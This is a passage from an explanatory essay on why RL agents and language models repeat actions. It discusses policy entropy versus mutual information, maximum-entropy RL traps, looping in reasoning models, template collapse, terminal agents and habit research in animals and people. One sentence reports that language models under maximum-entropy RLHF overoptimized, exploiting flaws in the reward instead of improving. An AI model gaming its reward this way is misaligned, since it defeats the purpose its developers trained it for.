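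The essayist had suggested that a language model with almost no policy entropy sees no alternatives, while an outside researcher does. The commenter thought this mixed up the two meanings. A model may give the same answer every time and still be unable to predict it in advance.

Suppose the bar agent knows its own policy and refuses only the friend. Before the phone rings, it can't be sure of its next answer because it doesn't know who will call. Learning who is calling removes that uncertainty. If the agent refused at random, learning this wouldn't reduce its uncertainty. The average reduction in uncertainty from learning who is calling is exactly I(S;A).

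Rentschler and Roberts saw something similar when they repeated the three-option task with the same payoffs but different random histories in the agent's memory. The agent's choices varied widely across trials at first and became more uniform as it gathered evidence. An observer who couldn't see the histories would count the variation as randomness, although much of it came from differences in what the agent remembered. Entropy can also describe what a learner doesn't know about someone else. In imitation learning, Taricco explains, maximizing entropy provides a way to choose among behaviours that are all consistent with an expert's.

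The commenter claimed that an agent's uncertainty about itself is strictly connected to its adaptability, because an agent that hasn't yet worked out how to handle a new situation can't know what it will do. That seems right, but an agent can be uncertain about itself without being adaptable. It could deliberate for an hour over each invitation, unable to predict its decision, and still accept every one.

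### A corridor that calls for randomness

In some problems, a random policy does better than any deterministic policy with the same observations. Sutton and Barto give a small example in *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. An agent starts at the left end of a corridor with three positions and has to leave at the right end. It gets a reward of -1 for each step. In the middle position, "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. All three positions look the same to the agent.

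A deterministic policy without memory never gets out. If it always chooses right, it moves back and forth between the first two positions. If it always chooses left, it stays against the wall. Now suppose it chooses right with probability p. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the average numbers of steps needed from each position, then

T₁ = 1 + pT₂ + (1 − p)T₁

T₂ = 1 + pT₁ + (1 − p)T₃

T₃ = 1 + (1 − p)T₂

and solving these for the starting position gives

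T₁ = 2(2 − p) / [p(1 − p)]

The agent needs the fewest steps on average, 11.7, when p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The table compares this policy with others, including some that have more information.

| What the agent can use | Policy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always right, or always left | Never leaves |
| Nothing | Left 95% of the time | 82.1 |
| Nothing | Right 95% of the time | 44.2 |
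| Nothing | Right 50% of the time | 12.0 |
| Nothing | Right 59% of the time | 11.7 |
| Can recognize the last position | Right there, right 41% of the time elsewhere | 6.8 |
| Knows its position | Right, left, right | 3 |

An ε-greedy agent that chose at random on a tenth of its steps would follow one of the two policies that choose one direction 95 percent of the time. This small amount of randomness gets the agent out, but slowly. Choosing each direction with equal probability does almost as well as the best random policy, which has 0.98 bits of entropy per step, close to the maximum of 1.

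Information helps much more than any amount of randomness here. Recognizing only the last position saves nearly five steps, and an agent that always knows where it is can exit in three steps without any randomness. An agent with one bit of memory can do the same by remembering its previous move, since it can start with right and then alternate.

The corridor also shows that rewarding good actions doesn't drive entropy to zero if the best available policy is random, which qualifies the low-entropy account of training. In Sutton and Barto's experiment, REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm, approached the best random policy with a suitable learning rate.

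Randomness wouldn't help a bar agent that couldn't see who was asking. If it accepts with probability p, it earns an average of 0.8p per invitation, which is highest at p = 1. Its answer doesn't affect who calls next, so its reward rises linearly with p. In the corridor, the agent must go right in some positions and left in another to reach the exit, so the formula contains the product p(1 − p).

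Research on *partially observable* problems, in which different states can look alike, has generalized this. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that every such problem has an optimal memoryless policy with only limited randomness. *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) explains that the more an agent's observations reveal about the true state, the less randomness it needs. If an observation can come from only one state, the agent loses nothing by always responding to it in the same way. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves this using the fact that the return is then a ratio of two linear functions of the action probabilities, and such a ratio is always highest at a deterministic choice.

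### Repeating a wrong guess

An agent can also lack information when it sees everything relevant but hasn't learned to interpret it. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing. The agent saw a picture and had to name the item. Each wrong guess carried a penalty of 1, and the agent had to keep guessing from the same picture until it was right.

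Ghosh and colleagues trained the agent with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label at every step, because the picture stayed the same. They compared it with an agent that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked through the labels in order of confidence. Both did better on new pictures, although all three performed equally well in training.

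After a wrong first guess, an agent that picks randomly from all ten labels each time needs ten more guesses on average. An agent that eliminates failed labels needs at most nine more, and five on average even if it tries the remaining labels in an arbitrary order. Elimination requires no randomness, but the agent has to remember which guesses have failed.

The agent keeps doing something that has just failed, which is close to the rigidity the essayist described. Raising its entropy would help, but letting the policy use its own record of mistakes helps more. The policy had no need to learn to use that record in training, because its first guess on familiar pictures was already right. A developer who tried only raising the entropy might conclude that low entropy had been the cause.

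### When rewarding entropy misleads training

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds an entropy bonus, weighted by α, to the reward at every step. SAC, the algorithm from the simulated movement tasks, works this way. The bonus alone makes a state more valuable if the agent can act randomly there without losing much reward.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In either state, the agent then chooses another number. In the good state, it earns +1 if that number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, it earns −1 whatever it chooses. To maximize its reward, the agent should go to the good state and choose a number close to zero.

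With α = 1, a state where numbers in a range of width w earn a reward of r, and all others earn far less, has a value of about r + ln w. The good state's value is 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61, and the bad state's is −1 + ln 2 = −0.31. (Zhang and colleagues apply a discount of 0.99, which gives −0.603 and −0.304.) The bad state's range is ten times as wide, which adds ln 10, or 2.30, and outweighs the difference of 2 in reward. SAC learned to go to the bad state almost every time, while PPO, without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good one.

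More exploration wouldn't correct this, because the objective favours the bad state even when the agent knows all the rewards. Lowering α below about 0.87 would fix this example. But Zhang and colleagues prove that adding intermediate states to any problem can make the maximum-entropy policy arbitrarily bad without changing which policy earns the most reward. They don't show how often such traps occur.

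The experiments suggest that they do occur in control tasks that require precision. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC quickly learned to fly the quadrotor with simplified flight dynamics, but it always failed when it had to control all four rotors under realistic dynamics, where PPO succeeded.

SAC and PPO differ in more than entropy, so this comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues trained a second value estimate on the experience that SAC had collected, without the entropy term. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, the estimate without entropy favoured steering back towards it, while the estimate with entropy favoured an action that took the vehicle further away. They then modified SAC to use the estimate without entropy whenever the two differed greatly, which corrected most of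 the errors in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. These results are much better evidence that the entropy term caused the failures. Automatically tuning α helped in some of the difficult tasks, but SAC still didn't surpass PPO.

SAC did better on three other tasks. In one, the agent had to get round a wall, but moving straight towards the goal brought an immediate reward. The PPO agent settled in front of the wall, and as its policy became less random, it became even less likely to find a way round. The SAC agent got past the wall, so the same entropy term that ruined the quadrotor's flight prevented the premature collapse that the low-entropy explanation describes. Whether the term helps depends on whether the agent can recover from an imprecise action.

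*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports related problems in language models given maximum-entropy training without the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. When models trained online, on their own new answers, training was often unstable and showed signs of overoptimization, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward instead of improving. This happened even at low learning rates. Entropy tended to rise along with the instability, but the correlation doesn't establish which caused which. SimPO, which the paper interprets as a form of maximum-entropy training, does well when trained on a fixed set of comparisons, possibly because the fixed data keep the model from drifting too far.

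## Does more randomness restore sensitivity to context?

Raising the temperature makes a policy's actions more random. It can also make them depend more on the state, but only if the policy's scores for those actions vary with the state. Suppose the bar agent scores yes at 7 and no at 0, whoever the caller is. At a higher temperature it refuses more often, but at the same rate for every caller, so the mutual information between caller and answer stays at 0.

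Suppose the score for yes is 7 for ordinary callers but only 3 for the friend. The agent has learned to distinguish the friend, but *greedy decoding* (temperature 0) doesn't show this, because it always takes the action with the highest score, which is yes in both cases. At temperature 1 the agent refuses the friend 4.7 percent of the time and others 0.09 percent, and its average return is 0.804, slightly above the 0.800 it gets with greedy decoding. At temperature 3 it refuses the friend 27 percent of the time, but it also refuses 9 percent of the harmless invitations, and its return falls to 0.747. Between temperatures 1 and 3, policy entropy rises from 0.04 to 0.47 bits, while mutual information rises only from 0.013 to 0.017. More randomness can therefore reveal only distinctions that the policy has already learned.

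### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, sometimes get stuck repeating the same text, so most providers recommend a fairly high temperature. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a higher temperature fixes the cause of the looping or only reduces the repetition.

Nine open models each generated 20 answers to every AIME problem from 2024 and 2025 at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. An answer counted as looping if some 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) appeared in it at least 20 times. The definition is strict because mathematical writing is repetitive even when a model isn't looping. When the threshold was loosened to 10-grams that appeared 10 times, nearly all the extra answers inspected were false alarms, for example because the model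 had good reason to reuse an expression.

Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. This fits the low-entropy explanation, but the differences between models don't. OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained by *distillation*, in which a student model learns from text that a teacher model wrote. Under greedy decoding, it looped in 30 percent of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4 percent. Greedy decoding removes the randomness from both models, so a difference in randomness can't explain the gap. If the student had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly, it would loop as rarely as the teacher.

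Harder problems also caused more loops. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the hardest third with the easiest third at temperature 0. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its answers to the hard problems and 13 percent to the easy ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception. They often found the answer but then kept repeating that they were about to present it, and they did this more on problems they could solve.

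Reinforcement learning made little difference to looping in the one pair of models that allows a comparison. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43 percent of its answers under greedy decoding, and a version with some additional reinforcement learning looped in 45 percent.

One of the loops shows that the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, lacked key insights into the problem. The task was to find the probability that the last word contains G when twelve letters are randomly paired into six two-letter words, with the letters of each word in alphabetical order. The student counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeated that each word is a sorted pair until it ran out of space. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off where the final loop began and had both models continue it 50 times each. GPT-5 judged whether each continuation contained any of the key insights. At temperature 0.7, one of the student's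 continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, the counts were 8 and 32. The extra randomness helped the student, but it still found a key insight far less often than the teacher did at the lower temperature.

### Why a hard step leads to repetition

Pipis and colleagues explain such loops with a short result, their Proposition 3.1. Suppose there are n kinds of context, all equally common, and each has its own correct next step. In every context, the training data contain the correct step with probability 1 − p, and an easy action, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. The easy action is the same everywhere. Now take a learner that can't tell the contexts apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Call these q₀ for the easy action and q₁ to qₙ for the correct steps. Training minimizes the average loss

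−p ln q₀ − [(1 − p)/n] Σᵢ ln qᵢ

A loss of this form is smallest when each predicted probability equals the action's overall frequency in the data. The easy action therefore has probability q₀ = p, and the rest is divided equally among the correct steps, at (1 − p)/n each.

With p = 0.3 and five correct steps that the learner can't distinguish, each step gets a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. The easy action has 0.3, so greedy decoding picks it every time, even though the data favoured the correct step by 0.7 to 0.3 in every context. The same happens with only three such steps, because 0.7/3 is less than 0.3.

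The student in this example is more random than its teacher. At temperature 1, the teacher's policy entropy is 0.88 bits and the student's is 2.51. Both have a marginal action entropy of 2.51 bits. Subtracting policy entropy from marginal entropy gives the amount by which actions depend on context, which is 1.63 bits for the teacher and zero for the student. In the student, those 1.63 bits have become randomness. A developer who monitored only policy entropy would think the teacher was more rigid. The student loops under greedy decoding, which removes the randomness and always picks the most common action overall.

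The formula also predicts what temperature can do for each of them.

| Temperature | Student repeats the easy action | Student takes the correct step | Teacher takes the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 60% |
| Very high | 17% | 17% | 50% |

More randomness improves the student's performance but worsens the teacher's. Even at the highest temperatures, the student takes the correct step only one time in six, the same rate as choosing at random.

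This is a form of the simplicity explanation, since the student ignores the context, but it doesn't require the kind of penalty on information that policy compression assumes. The student hasn't learned to distinguish the contexts, even though it would benefit from doing so.

### Loops in a star-shaped graph

Real chains of thought are too complicated to sort into easy and hard actions with known probabilities, so Pipis and colleagues built a task where this is possible. In the task's graph, a start node leads to a root, and five separate paths lead out from the root, one of them to the goal. A small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives the list of connections and must write out a walk from the start to the goal. The walks it was trained on took a step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

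Jumping back is easy to learn, and so is each step along a path, because there is only one way forward. The hard decision is at the root, where the network must trace the correct path back from the goal to choose it. Standard training fails to teach this when the paths are long, so the network should then behave like the student in the proposition, choosing each path with probability 0.14 and going back with probability 0.3.

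Under greedy decoding, the network mostly moved back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal only 5.5 percent of the time, whereas picking a path at random would succeed 20 percent of the time. At higher temperatures the loops became much rarer, but accuracy rose only to about 20 percent. The training walks never included a wrong path, so the network had learned to take the same path again after every return.

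In a second version, the training walks sometimes took a wrong path before returning to the start. Greedy decoding still almost always failed, but at temperature 1 the network reached the goal in about 72 percent of cases. A perfect learner with the same length limit nearly always succeeds. The network's walks averaged 67.4 steps, 2.74 times the perfect learner's 24.6. Higher temperature stopped the network from getting stuck, but it still wandered because it hadn't learned which path to take. Similarly, on AIME problems, the distilled models wrote longer answers than their teacher even at temperatures that mostly eliminated loops.

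Shortening the paths made the decision easier and removed the loops without any added randomness. The same network learned to choose correctly at the root, and its greedy accuracy was nearly perfect. Making the network smaller brought the loops back. On a version of the short-path task, a 12-layer network never returned from the root to the start under greedy decoding, a two-layer network did so about 10 times per walk, and a one-layer network about 53 times. Too little capacity can therefore make a network insensitive to context.

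(Pipis and colleagues retrained these small networks after a reader noticed a software error, so the figures differ from those in the first version of the paper. The error didn't affect the tests on open models.)

### The same mistake again

In some loops, the model makes progress but keeps repeating the same mistake. In another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It reached a contradiction and started again several times, each time making the same error and reaching the same contradiction.

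To reproduce this, Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that there was nothing hard to learn. Each walk picked one of the five paths from the root at random, followed it to the end and, if that wasn't the goal, returned to the root and picked again. A perfect learner gives each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were typically within 0.05 of this, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next. Under greedy decoding, it chose the same path on consecutive visits 80 percent of the time. On average, it took its most-visited path about 12 times per walk, and it found the goal in only 44 percent of cases.

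Some of the persistence must come from the network's learned preferences, not just from copying its earlier choices, which it could see. The path it ranked second also stayed the same 60 percent of the time, even though greedy decoding never takes the second choice and so left no such choice to copy.

Raising the temperature fully fixes the problem here. At positive temperatures, accuracy rose to about 99 percent, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as the perfect learner's (29.6 and 29.9 steps). The errors were small enough for a little randomness to outweigh them, whereas no temperature could have made up for the missing knowledge in the earlier task.

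Another remedy required no randomness when the network chose its path. In this version, the training walks lowered the probability of each visited path by 0.1 and gave that probability to the unvisited paths. The network trained on these walks reached the goal every time under greedy decoding and never took the same path twice. It had learned to use the record of what it had already tried, much as an agent can find the right label for a picture by ruling out its failed guesses.

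Loops also tend to strengthen themselves. Once OpenThinker3-1.5B had begun to repeat a passage, its confidence in the next token rose towards 100 percent. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this effect in the graph task by making one training walk in 1,000 a pure loop. Repetition therefore lowers entropy, so low entropy measured during a loop doesn't show that low entropy started it.

### How training can erase the input

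Template collapse, in which a model's reasoning is much the same whatever the input, develops during training, whereas the loops appear when a finished model writes its answer. Wang and colleagues trained language-model agents and found that the estimated mutual information between input and reasoning fell well before the success rate did, while the entropy of the reasoning stayed high. They attribute this to some training updates carrying almost no information about the task.

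The part of an update that comes from the task depends on differences in reward between attempts at the same prompt. Wang and colleagues show that its size can't exceed a constant times the standard deviation of those rewards. But training also includes regularization, here a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which keeps acting even when every attempt earns the same reward. When they sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task's part of the update grew steadily from the lowest group to the highest, while the part from regularization stayed the same. Regularization therefore dominates the update on prompts with little reward variance.

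Suppose the bar agent has learned to almost always refuse the friend and accept everyone else. All its attempts at any one invitation then earn the same reward, so only the regularization changes the policy. The entropy bonus pushes the agent towards an even split between accepting and refusing, which increases randomness and reduces mutual information.

In the bar the process soon stops, because occasional mistakes make the rewards vary again. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.2, the agent settles at the right answer 99.3 percent of the time. Reasoning text may be less protected, because many different texts can lead to the same action and so to the same reward. The text can then lose its connection to the prompt without any penalty, at least for a while.

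The explanation seems more convincing for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues treat both as independent of the input because both apply with the same strength to every prompt. But the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the original model, so if that model's reasoning depended on the prompt, the penalty should help preserve that dependence.

Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the entropy bonus, the obvious remedy for rigidity. This changed the entropy of the reasoning more than its mutual information, and it rarely produced models with both high mutual information and clearly better results. Too strong a bonus made performance collapse. Varying the KL penalty didn't help much either. When they made the environment more random, the entropy of the reasoning rose and its mutual information fell.

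To test the effect of reward variance, Wang and colleagues divided the prompts for the box-pushing game Sokoban into quarters by variance and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the highest quarter solved 21.1 percent of the puzzles and had an information score of 0.95, compared with 11.0 percent and 0.73 for the model trained on the lowest. Entropy didn't follow the same order. This is good evidence that reward variance matters, but under any theory a model learns little from prompts whose attempts all earn the same reward, so we would expect the difference in success even without template collapse. The difference in information score is more specific evidence for template collapse.

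### What a correlation of 0.39 can carry

Wang and colleagues compared each measure with the agents' success rates across runs with different regularization and filtering. The best information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. They conclude that mutual information is the better measure to monitor, and that entropy is misleading because it correlates negatively with success.

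A rank correlation of 0.39 is modest. Differences in mutual information account for roughly 15 percent of the variation in the runs' success rankings. If the two quantities are roughly normally distributed, the run with more mutual information is the more successful of any two about 63 percent of the time. Choosing the run with lower entropy would be right about 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

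With 20 runs, a correlation of 0.39 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.71, and with 100 runs from about 0.21 to 0.54. A correlation of −0.14 would be compatible with zero in both cases, so the claim that high entropy is a bad sign has weak support. The 0.39 is also the highest among several related measures, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

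We also can't conclude from the correlation that mutual information causes success. Some runs used stronger filtering than others, and filtering could improve both independently. Mutual information is useful as a warning to look more closely, and it detects a problem that entropy misses, but it isn't accurate enough to be the only basis for judging which of two models is better.

### Filtering out uninformative prompts

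If updates on low-variance prompts make the policy less sensitive to its input, leaving those prompts out should help. Before each update, Wang and colleagues ranked the prompts by the variance of their rewards. They kept the top prompts that together accounted for a set share of the total variance, such as 90 percent, and discarded the rest.

With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, filtering raised peak success from 12.9 to 28.9 percent in Sokoban and from 67.0 to 77.9 percent in Frozen Lake. It made almost no difference on two sets of mathematical tasks where the model already succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The largest gain, from 19.5 to 79.0 percent, came from a model that was given Frozen Lake as images. Of the 40 combinations of model, algorithm and task in the main comparison, 30 improved, two stayed the same and eight got worse by at most 3 points.

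In a separate test with GRPO on Frozen Lake, filtering reduced success by 5 points. All the prompts had similar reward variance, so the filter discarded data more or less arbitrarily. The floor in Frozen Lake can also be slippery, which makes the agent slide in random directions. When Wang and colleagues increased this randomness to 80 percent or more, the benefit of filtering disappeared. Rewards then vary because of luck, so high variance no longer indicates which prompts the agent can learn from.

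The gain from filtering may not come entirely from restored sensitivity. Wang and colleagues varied how they divided 128 attempts per update among prompts. With 8 prompts and 16 attempts at each, filtering raised success in Sokoban from 15.6 to 23.6 percent. But one attempt at each of 128 prompts also gave 23.6 percent without filtering. Training on more varied prompts may therefore achieve part of the same gain.

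The other result came from a filter that kept every prompt but used only the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards. Success rose from 12.9 to 16.8 percent, while the information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. With the normal filter, success was 23.6 percent and the score was 1.80. So in one of the two cases, the agent improved while its reasoning depended much less on the prompt, which suggests that an agent can write boilerplate and still choose better actions.

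### Terminal agents that change tactics

The best evidence that more randomness helps comes from agents that work in a computer terminal. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained agents on recorded sessions and then with GRPO. Developers normally train such agents to predict only the recorded commands, but Zhang and colleagues also trained some to predict the terminal's output, so that they would learn what commands do.

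The 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way had higher entropy after reinforcement learning than the one trained only on commands (0.779 against 0.716). On a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, it succeeded slightly less often in a single attempt (11.0 percent against 12.3 percent), but it solved more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0 percent against 23.6 percent).

Zhang and colleagues then compared two higher-entropy agents with two lower-entropy ones. When progress stalled, the higher-entropy pair switched to a new approach, such as a different tool or a script, 42 times in total. The lower-entropy pair did so 16 times, and more often reset the terminal or rewrote the same file. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine that needed more memory than the default. The successful agent changed one launch setting at a time, including the memory, until the machine started,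 while the others kept trying much the same launch command.

This looks like the flexibility that the low-entropy explanation predicts, but the comparison shows only a correlation across four agents that also differ in their training. The two with higher entropy had practised predicting terminal output alongside choosing commands, one on the recordings and the other during reinforcement learning. Of the two with lower entropy, one had never practised this and the other had done so only in a separate, earlier stage. Knowing what a command is likely to do could make an agent less certain of a single best command and also quicker to see that its approach has failed. The counts are also small for agents that each made up to 16 attempts at 89 tasks, and they don't account for how often each agent got stuck.

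In one test, Zhang and colleagues changed entropy alone by raising the sampling temperature of the agent trained only on commands from 0.6 to 0.64, to match the better agent's entropy. Its success rates changed by at most 0.7 points, it solved no additional task, and the gap between the two agents at 16 attempts remained. The test measured success and not changes of tactic, but it suggests that the better agent's advantage came from which alternatives it was likely to try. That agent's extra entropy appeared mostly late in each command, where the settings and file names are, while the first few tokens were about as predictable as in the other agent.

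The same study also measured how often an agent responded to an error by repeating exactly the same command.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter agent | Entropy | Same command again after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 0.683 | 55.5% |
| Commands and terminal output | 0.706 | 51.9% |
| Terminal output first, then commands | 0.704 | 48.0% |
| Commands and output from unrelated sessions | 0.702 | 75.9% |
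| Commands only, then GRPO | 0.716 | 0.7% |
| Commands and terminal output, then GRPO | 0.779 | 0.9% |
| Terminal output first, then commands, then GRPO | 0.684 | 0.9% |

The agent in the fourth row learned from recordings in which Zhang and colleagues had paired commands with output from other sessions. Its entropy was almost as high as that of the agent trained on the true output, but it repeated the failed command after three out of four errors. It had learned that output varies, but not how its commands affect that output.

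Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated these repeats in all three agents that received it. In the last row's agent, repeats nearly disappeared while entropy fell from 0.704 to 0.684. Its final entropy was almost the same as that of the first row's agent, which repeated itself about 60 times as often. The measure counts only exact repeats, so it would miss an agent that changes one irrelevant character each time. Even so, these agents learned to stop reissuing a command that had just failed, and they didn't need more randomness to do it.

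## Repetition from reward or repetition from habit?

An agent that reissues a failed command may do so because the command has worked best so far, or only because it has issued that command so often. The bar agent may say yes because yes has earned high rewards, or because it always says yes. These two reasons are hard to tell apart in ordinary training, because agents mostly repeat actions that were rewarded. Researchers have to separate them deliberately, and psychologists who study animals have worked on this since the 1980s.

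### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists' standard test for habit is *outcome devaluation*. Adams and Dickinson developed it with rats, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes it in detail. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets. If the rat was pressing to get the pellets, it should now press less than a rat whose pellets kept their value. If it presses just as much, they call the pressing a habit.

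The experimenters withhold the pellets during the test because the rat could otherwise learn something new from eating them. In *Stimulus control of habits*, a study of rats trained on two levers, rats that had learned to associate the pellets with nausea pressed as much as rats that had not when no pellets were given. Once the pellets returned, the first group pressed less.

Throughout the tests, all these rats strongly preferred the lever that matched the current signal. So a habit in this sense can have high policy complexity, even though it does not depend on the value of the outcome.

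The effect of devaluation also depends on the amount of training. According to de Wit and colleagues, rats press less for devalued pellets after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) describes the same progression from voluntary action to habit.

But repetition doesn't always have this effect. On an *interval* schedule, a pellet becomes available after some time, so extra presses earn little. On a *ratio* schedule, each pellet requires a number of presses, so faster pressing earns more. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that rats on ratio schedules seemed to become more goal-directed with further training.

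### Overtraining in people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues published what was then the only demonstration that overtraining creates habits in people. Their 31 volunteers learned to press one key for M&Ms and another for Fritos, with a different abstract image signalling each snack. One group trained for one day and the other for three. The volunteers then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them, and were tested on the keys again without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

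De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time. Two attempts closely followed the 2009 procedure. In one, with 64 people, the three-day group had pressed the keys an average of 8,642 times before the test and the one-day group 1,897 times. After eating their fill of one snack, the three-day group reduced its pressing for that snack by 0.40 presses per second and the one-day group by 0.24. The difference between the groups was not significant, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect of training by about four to one.

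Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues later failed to replicate the effect too. Most of their participants kept pressing for the devalued snack after only one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that more training has no further effect.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that the snacks had often not lost their value. The participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they won. Some may have wanted the snack for later, and others may have pressed out of boredom. Someone who presses a key to get a snack they still want is pursuing a goal, but the test would count this as a habit.

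To avoid the problem, the researchers replaced the snacks with money. They trained 107 students for either one day or three days to press keys to collect gold bars and diamonds, each of which increased their pay. After training, the researchers told them that one of the two items would now reduce it. Both groups pressed far less for that item, and the amount of training again made no significant difference. A cluster analysis classed 31 of the 55 people with one day of training and 40 of the 52 with three days as adjusting strongly, so longer training if anything made people more flexible.

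People whose ratings distinguished the two items less after the announcement also changed their pressing less (a rank correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the two snack studies. These correlations are weak, so failed devaluation probably explains only some of the persistence. An announcement about money may also make people stop and think in a way that a full stomach doesn't, so the money experiment could have suppressed real habits as well as removing false ones.

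Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments that offer some evidence that people do have such habits. People fell back on a trained response when they had to answer quickly, but the same people gave the new correct response when they had time to prepare. People may therefore persist in a trained response because the habit is strong or because their ability to override it is weak. De Wit and colleagues think their results favour the second explanation for people with compulsive disorders, who often do badly in devaluation tests.

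### Stored values or stored choices

An agent that predicted and evaluated the outcome of each action before choosing would stop taking an action as soon as its outcome lost value. An agent that keeps taking the action must be relying on something it stored earlier, but researchers disagree about what that is. One theory, common in reinforcement learning, is that the agent stores a value for each action, based on the rewards that followed it. Another is that it stores only how often it has chosen each action.

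On the first theory, taking action a and receiving reward r changes the stored value Q(a) by

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. On the second theory, the same choice changes a record of past choices, C:

C(a) ← C(a) + κ[1 − C(a)]

Here κ is another rate between 0 and 1, and the records of all other actions shrink by a factor of 1 − κ.

Suppose the bar agent has accepted harmless invitations for so long that Q(yes) and C(yes) are both 1. It then hears that every future visit will carry a penalty of 1. The announcement changes neither number, so both theories predict that the agent will accept the next invitation. A devaluation test therefore can't distinguish repetition based on past reward from repetition based on past frequency.

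Feedback can distinguish repetition from reward from repetition from habit. With α = 0.1, each visit moves Q(yes) a tenth of the way towards −1. After seven visits it falls below 0, the value of refusing, and an agent that follows stored values stops going. But each acceptance keeps C(yes) at 1, so an agent that followed only its record of past choices would keep accepting forever.

Stored choices can't explain why an animal starts pressing a lever, so the second theory also needs a goal-directed system that selects actions early on and can later override the habit. This makes the theory harder to test, because the rats that pressed less when the pellets returned may have updated a stored value, or their goal-directed system may have overridden the habit.

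Better evidence comes from actions that are frequent but not better rewarded. Lai and Gershman's participants preferred a key they often used for another image over an equally unrewarded alternative. Policy compression also predicts this preference. The preference suggests that people keep some record of their choices separate from the rewards.

### When perseveration looks like optimism

Researchers often infer how someone learns by fitting a model to that person's choices. Many such models have one learning rate for outcomes that are better than expected, α₊, and another for outcomes that are worse, α₋. A higher fitted α₊ can mean that the person learns more from good news than from bad, but it can also occur when someone learns equally from both and tends to repeat choices.

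Suppose a learner chooses between two options that each pay either 1 or 0, and initially values both at 0.5. It has a single learning rate of 0.3 and chooses by softmax at a temperature of 0.25. It also adds 0.4 to the score of the option it chose last.

After a win, the chosen option's value rises to 0.65. Its score then exceeds the other option's by 0.15/0.25 + 0.4 = 1.0, and the learner repeats its choice 73 percent of the time. After a loss, the value falls to 0.35 and the difference in scores is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the learner repeats its choice 45 percent of the time.

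We can also fit a model that has no bonus for repetition but has two learning rates and the same temperature. To produce score differences of 1.0 and −0.2, the values must differ by 0.25 after a win and −0.05 after a loss, which requires α₊ = 0.5 and α₋ = 0.1. The fitted learning rate is therefore five times as high for wins as for losses, although the learner actually learns equally fast from both.

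The remedy is to include both possibilities in one model. Each option's score becomes

score(a) = Q(a)/T + φC(a)

where T is the temperature and φ is the strength of perseveration, while the model keeps its two learning rates. (In the example, φ = 0.4 and κ = 1, so C records only the last choice.)

Longer sequences of outcomes can separate the two explanations, though data from single outcomes couldn't. After three wins in a row on the same option, the optimist and the perseverating learner would each choose it again about 85 percent of the time. After three losses in a row, the optimist would choose it again 37 percent of the time and the perseverating learner 29 percent. The perseverating learner has learned from each loss at the full rate, while its bonus for repetition has stayed at 0.4.

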